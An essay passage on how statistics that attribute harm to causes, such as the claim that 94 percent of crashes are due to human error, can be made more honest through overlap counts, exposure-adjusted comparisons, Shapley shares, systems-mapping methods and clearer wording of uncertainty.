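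They advise choosing policies that help across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied below the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader has a point, because the prediction about restrictions is also a judgment about an event with no past cases, made without a number.

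Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they say that a government owes people an explanation. If it bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it has to tell those companies why they must accept the ban, and "the median researcher said 5 percent" doesn't explain why. The government could instead point to a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and to evidence that a given model provides such help, which critics could then test.

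## How can such statistics be made more honest?

Researchers can correct many of these faults by publishing more of what they have already recorded, and people who quote a figure can correct others by quoting a few more of the words that came with it. Openness helps others find mistakes, although a team can publish every detail of its method and still have counted the wrong thing. Anyone could see that the 80 percent ransomware figure covered only ten criminal groups because the paper included a table of them.

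### Count every factor and publish the overlaps

A team that records every contributing factor in a case doesn't have to assign mixed cases to whichever factor came last. It should also publish how many cases had each combination of factors. In the county with 100 crashes, 60 were mixed, 30 involved only the driver and 10 involved only the road. A reader can work out from those three numbers how many crashes better driving, better roads or both would prevent.

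Officials were using language of this kind before the crash survey began. GAO's *Highway Safety* (2003), a report from Congress's audit office, told legislators that many factors combine to produce a crash and that "there is rarely a single cause". It also said that human factors seemed to be the most common, so an official can acknowledge how often drivers make mistakes without presenting that as the whole explanation.

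Coders may need help looking beyond the driver. *Reassessing Crash Causation Factors and Crash Types*, part of a World Road Association (PIARC) manual, cites a 2003 argument by Kimber that "driver behavior" is such a wide category that researchers could fall back on it whenever the evidence was incomplete. An "unknown" option helps. The Haddon Matrix, which the National Academies recommend to road safety staff, also helps. This grid has the road user, the vehicle and the environment on one side, and the periods before, during and after the crash on the other. For the pickup truck that spun in the rain, a coder would enter the driver's speed, the worn tires and the wet road in the "before" boxes. The remaining boxes would prompt questions about the concrete barrier, the seat belts and how quickly help arrived.

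Publishing overlaps between causes takes time, and a team has to judge whether each factor contributed to the crash. A list of associated factors, like the one in the US survey, doesn't establish which of them were causes. Teams will often be unsure, and the Indiana team's practice of rating each cause as certain, probable or possible is still a good way to handle that.

### Publish the comparison, the rules and the disagreements

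Any claim that a factor caused a share of harm compares the real world with an imagined one, so anyone making the claim should describe the imagined world. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) points out that an attributable fraction refers to a population in which the risk factor was always absent, not one that has just eliminated it. If everyone quit smoking today, strokes next year would therefore not fall by the full share attributed to smoking, because past smoking has already done some damage.

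The harm due to an AI system also depends on what would have happened without it. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the alternative might have been a nurse, a web search or no advice at all, and the harm due to the chatbot is different in each case. A team can state the alternative in one sentence, but when it tries to, it may find that it has no evidence about what would have happened.

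A codebook, the written rules for sorting cases, lets outsiders see how a team would have classified a crash involving a dazzled driver or a hidden stop sign. To show whether coders apply the rules consistently, a second person should code some of the cases without seeing the first person's answers. The team can then report agreement for each category, corrected for chance with a measure such as Cohen's kappa. Recoding a tenth of the US survey's crashes would have meant reading 547 files again, a modest amount of work for a national survey. This would have tested how people interpreted the evidence, but not how well they had gathered it.

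Where experts disagree about a rule, the team can publish the result under each version. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. Because nobody knows exactly which incidents a person would have reported to the police, it uses a range of assumptions for both groups. NHTSA could likewise have printed two driver shares, 94 percent under its own rule and about 86 percent if it had attributed every "too fast for conditions" crash to the road or the weather.

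Publishing several results also lets people quote whichever one suits them. A team can limit this by choosing its main rule before it sees the results and explaining the choice.

### Collect a comparison group

A count of failures should be reported with the number of occasions on which something could have failed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) applies this principle to AI systems already in use. Incident reports can alert people to a problem, but studies that account for exposure give much better evidence about whether one system is safer than another. Even then, the comparison is only valid if the two systems work under similar conditions.

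A percentage can mislead when it is reported without exposure, such as the number of miles driven. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but only 40 percent fewer in which they were hit from behind. Being hit from behind therefore makes up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60/0.32, or 1.9). Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often, when they are hit less often per mile.

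Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, set out 15 recommendations for such comparisons. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the checklist came out of a meeting of researchers, insurers and companies in Washington in January 2024. According to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), it should also help readers judge the quality of a study. Several of the recommendations deal with mistakes that are easy to miss:

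- **Count the same unit for both groups.** When two cars collide, there is one crash but two vehicles in a crash. Nationally, the rate per vehicle is 1.8 times the rate per crash. If a study uses the vehicle rate for automated cars and the crash rate for people, human drivers will seem to crash 44 percent less often than they do.
- **Look for outcomes that mean different things.** A company may tow an automated car because a light bump broke a sensor, while a person with the same damage would have driven home. Counting towed cars can therefore make automation look worse.
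- **Test the choices that matter most.** In one study of Waymo, 48 percent of the reported crashes changed the car's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, so leaving them out cuts the count almost in half.
- **Give crashes per mile, not miles per crash.** Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash sounds like the same improvement as going from 250,000 to 500,000. The first cuts crashes by 25 percent and the second by 50 percent.
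- **Don't stretch the conclusion.** A study of crashes with any injury can't establish how many deaths automation prevents.

The working group included staff from Waymo and Cruise, who had an interest in favorable results. The checklist offers some protection, because researchers who can't remove a bias are supposed to test how much it matters or make assumptions that underestimate the automated cars' safety. But it only "recommends" that they deal with differences in where and when the cars drive, while it "requires" them to deal with differences in crash reporting. They could meet every requirement and still compare slow streets with faster ones, as long as they disclosed this and kept their conclusions modest.

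The main difficulty with any such comparison is getting the data. Companies know how much their products are used, but most don't have to publish it. Sorting the incidents is also slow. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want better national data on crashes and mileage instead.

### When the shares have to add up to 100

Sometimes people need shares that total 100 percent, for example to divide a bill between two insurers. A fair way to calculate them is the method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. You remove the causes one at a time, credit each with the crashes its removal prevents, and average the results over every possible order.

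For the county, there are only two orders:

| Order | Credited to drivers | Credited to roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drivers, then fix roads | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fix roads, then correct drivers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the county corrects drivers first, that prevents 90 crashes, and fixing the roads prevents the other 10. If it fixes the roads first, that prevents 70, and correcting drivers prevents the other 30. Averaged over the two orders, drivers account for 60 crashes and roads for 40, which is the same as splitting the 60 mixed crashes equally. The clerk's 90 to 10 split comes from correcting drivers first, so the clerk had in effect chosen that order and ignored the other.

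Epidemiologists call the result an average attributable fraction. The calculation grows quickly as causes are added, because ten causes can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. Ferguson and colleagues, who studied ten risk factors for stroke, had a computer draw orders at random, and they recommend drawing at least 1,000.

A harder problem is that causes affect one another. A better diet lowers some people's blood pressure, which leaves fewer strokes for blood pressure treatment to prevent. Researchers therefore need a model of which factors influence which, and must assume that no unmeasured factor is distorting it. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024) provide software for the calculation in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, but the software can't determine whether the model and the assumption are correct.

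The method also needs a lot of data. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a 2026 study of 1,306 people with a liver disease, used Shapley's method to divide an effect among five features such as high blood sugar and a large waist. High blood sugar ranked first, but none of the five contributions was clearly different from zero. The researchers told readers to treat the ranking as descriptive.

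Teams can't always avoid this work by adding up figures they already have. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20 percent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30 percent have one that triples it, and nobody has both. Applying the standard formula to each exposure gives 16.7 and 37.5 percent, or 54.2 percent together, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44.4 percent of cases. The sum is too high because the formula treats everyone without the exposure in question as being at ordinary risk, even people with the other exposure. Counting the cases directly gives 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to the correct total.

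Even a correct Shapley share isn't enough to decide what to fix. The county's road share is 40, but fixing the roads alone would prevent 70 crashes. In a county where every crash involved both a mistake and a slick road, and either alone would have caused it, each would get a 50 percent share, but fixing only one would prevent no crashes.

The shares also depend on how finely an analyst divides the causes. Suppose the driver in each of the 60 mixed crashes was both speeding and looking away, and the crash would not have happened if either mistake had been absent. If the analyst lists these mistakes separately, each mixed crash has three causes, and only a third of it is attributed to the road. The drivers' total rises from 60 to 70 and the roads' falls from 40 to 30, although the crashes are the same.

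### Hauer's three tests

In his slides for the Ontario Road Safety Forum, Hauer proposes judging a preventive measure by how common the related factor is in crashes, how easy it is to change, and how much changing it would reduce the number and severity of crashes. An attribution statistic only helps establish how common the factor is.

Suppose the county is choosing between a campaign to improve driving and a program to resurface roads. These figures are invented:

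| | Driver campaign | Resurfacing |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that needed the factor | 90 | 70 |
| Share of the factor it would correct | 5% | 50% |
| Crashes prevented in a year | 4.5 | 35 |
| Cost for the year | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Cost per crash prevented | $22,000 | $57,000 |

Driver mistakes are more common, but resurfacing would prevent almost eight times as many crashes as the campaign does, because the county can fix half its slick roads and can hardly change how people drive. The campaign still costs less for each crash it prevents. If the county had only $100,000, the campaign might be the better choice, and if it had enough money, it could do both. The better choice could also change if the mixed crashes tended to be the deadliest.

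The Indiana team warned in the 1970s, in a passage Hauer quotes, that classifying a factor as human doesn't mean that "the most cost-effective solution will be one aimed at changing driver behavior". Hauer then asks what readers are supposed to do with the 92.6 percent. They can reasonably use it to decide where to look for possible remedies, but they then need evidence about the remedies themselves.

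The tests are expensive because they require that evidence. Case files can show how common a factor is, but someone has to try the campaign or resurface some roads to learn how much either helps. Oxfordshire ran a test of this kind in the 1930s, when it rebuilt 60 junctions and counted the accidents afterward.

### Mapping the whole system

Some investigators avoid percentages and instead map the factors that led to an accident. AcciMap, a method the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges these factors in levels, from government and regulators through company management to the people and equipment at the scene. The investigator draws lines to show which factors influenced which.

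Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). The investigator maps who was supposed to control what and what information they got back, then looks for why each control failed. For the 2018 Uber death, an investigator following a last-failure rule would stop at the safety driver's phone use, while one using CAST would also ask how Uber checked that its drivers were watching the road, what it did with the results, and what Arizona's officials knew about the tests.

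MIT OpenCourseWare's course slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against "root cause seduction". Believing in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control, so they fix one symptom after another and have the same accident again. Both methods correct this by making investigators look at the organizations behind the person who made the last mistake.

But investigators who use these methods often disagree. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a trial in which 30 safety specialists analyzed the Uber death twice, four weeks apart. With AcciMap, they had to put 37 factors at the right levels and draw the links between them. When the researchers compared ten of the analysts with one another, a typical pair agreed on 57 percent of the placements but only 27 percent of the links. In a similar comparison for CAST, agreement was 61 percent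 on matching factors to the controls that had failed and 56 percent on classifying the failures.

Agreement could be lower in practice, because the researchers gave everyone the list of factors and real investigators have to find them. It could also be higher, since most participants were new to the methods and had only an hour for each analysis. CAST performed better overall, but its users had a shorter list of 17 factors, which may explain some of the difference.

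Earlier research supports this. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Jun, Waterson and Filho, 2018) compared published analyses of the sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry, in 2014. The causes identified overlapped by 65 percent between analyses based on STAMP, the theory behind CAST, by 38 percent between AcciMap analyses, and by as little as 8 percent between the two methods. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared practitioners' analyses with an expert's and concluded that the match was not good enough for either method.

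Analysts may also disagree most about the organization's role in an incident, which is where these methods are most needed. In a healthcare study that the 2023 paper reviews, three teams mapped the same incident and drew 15, 21 and 31 links. They agreed more about what happened at the scene than about the organization's role.

Another objection is that a map doesn't produce a simple rate. A legislator can't use a diagram of one crash to work out how many deaths a median barrier would prevent. Counting the factors on many maps wouldn't help much either, because almost every map will include something about management and something about regulators, so every level would have a share near 100 percent.

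The two approaches work better together. A county could map ten crashes in depth and discover, say, that nobody inspects road drainage after storms. It could then add drainage to its codebook and check how often it comes up in the next thousand crashes and on similar roads where nobody crashed.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

People who quote a figure should include the verb the researchers used, the population they studied, the date and the range. Officials who quoted the 94 percent figure changed the verb and usually dropped the rest. One reason people drop the range is that they fear others will stop trusting the number, or the person quoting it, if they hear it could be wrong.

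That fear is mostly unjustified if the uncertainty is expressed in numbers. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read about one of three subjects, such as unemployment in Britain. Some saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7. These are the averages for all three subjects:

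| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made little difference to trust, while the vague warning reduced trust in the number by a full point. Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly and had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the last experiment, 1,531 people read a real BBC News article about unemployment. Those who saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty, but their trust did not measurably fall.

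Giving a range also had little effect on trust in other settings, even for predictions. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested 10,519 people in 12 countries with a statistic about Covid patients, and another 2,309 in Britain with current and predicted deaths. But they also cite an earlier study in which a range for future deaths reduced trust in scientists, so the question isn't completely settled.

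Adding the word "estimated" didn't make people see a number as more uncertain, so the word alone isn't an adequate warning. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range around a number, people didn't see the number as any less certain. Readers seem to notice a range without knowing whether it is wide. A writer may therefore need to explain what the range means, for example that the true change could be a rise or a fall.

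A range also wouldn't have prevented the misuse of the 94 percent figure. "Between 92 and 96 percent of crashes are caused by human error" is just as misleading as the original, because the main uncertainty was about what the number meant. None of these experiments tested how people react when a writer explains that a different definition would give a different result.

### Two rewrites

NHTSA's website used to state that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error". A more accurate version would be:

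> A US survey examined crashes from 2005 to 2007 in which an ambulance came and a vehicle needed a tow. Researchers assigned the immediate reason for the crash to a driver in about 94 percent of cases (92 to 96 percent). They did not judge what caused the crashes, and other factors, such as wet roads or worn tires, may have contributed.

This wording replaces "due to" with what the researchers did, and "serious" with the conditions a crash had to meet. Adding the number of crashes requires care, because the National Academies report that NHTSA evaluated 6,950, but the agency based its national estimates on about 5,470.

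The rewrite is at least four times as long, which is a problem in a speech. A speaker with time for only one sentence could say, "In a survey from 2005 to 2007, researchers found that the last thing to go wrong before a crash usually involved a driver." This leaves out the percentage, but few listeners need it.

The second example is entirely invented. Suppose a consumer group announces that "AI caused 70 percent of banking failures last year". Its files show that it collected 200 news reports of customers who lost money or access to their accounts, each about a separate failure, and that 140 of the reports mentioned AI. Two people then read all 200 and agree that 50 of the failures would not have happened without the AI system. They can't tell in another 30 cases. The group could write:

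> We found 200 banking failures in last year's news. AI was a necessary cause of at least 50 and possibly as many as 80 (25 to 40 percent), though other causes may also have been necessary. We don't know how many requests AI handled, so these figures don't show whether it fails more often than staff do.

If the banks later disclosed that AI had handled 80 percent of all requests, readers could see that its share of the reported failures, 70 percent, was smaller than its share of the work. That wouldn't prove that AI was safer than staff, since the banks might have given it the easy requests and reporters might have missed many of its mistakes. But it would give readers a very different impression than the 70 percent figure alone.

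### Questions to ask about a percentage

A reader who comes across a figure like these can usually learn a lot from a few questions:

- What did someone count, and how did those cases come to their attention?
- Does "caused by" mean that the factor came last, that it was present, that someone was at fault, or that the harm would not have happened without it?
- Where did cases with several causes go?
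- How common is the factor when nothing goes wrong?
- Would another team, using the same evidence, have reached a similar number?
- If it is a forecast, what exactly is supposed to happen, by when, and on what conditions?
- How much harm would the proposed remedy prevent, and what new harm might it cause?
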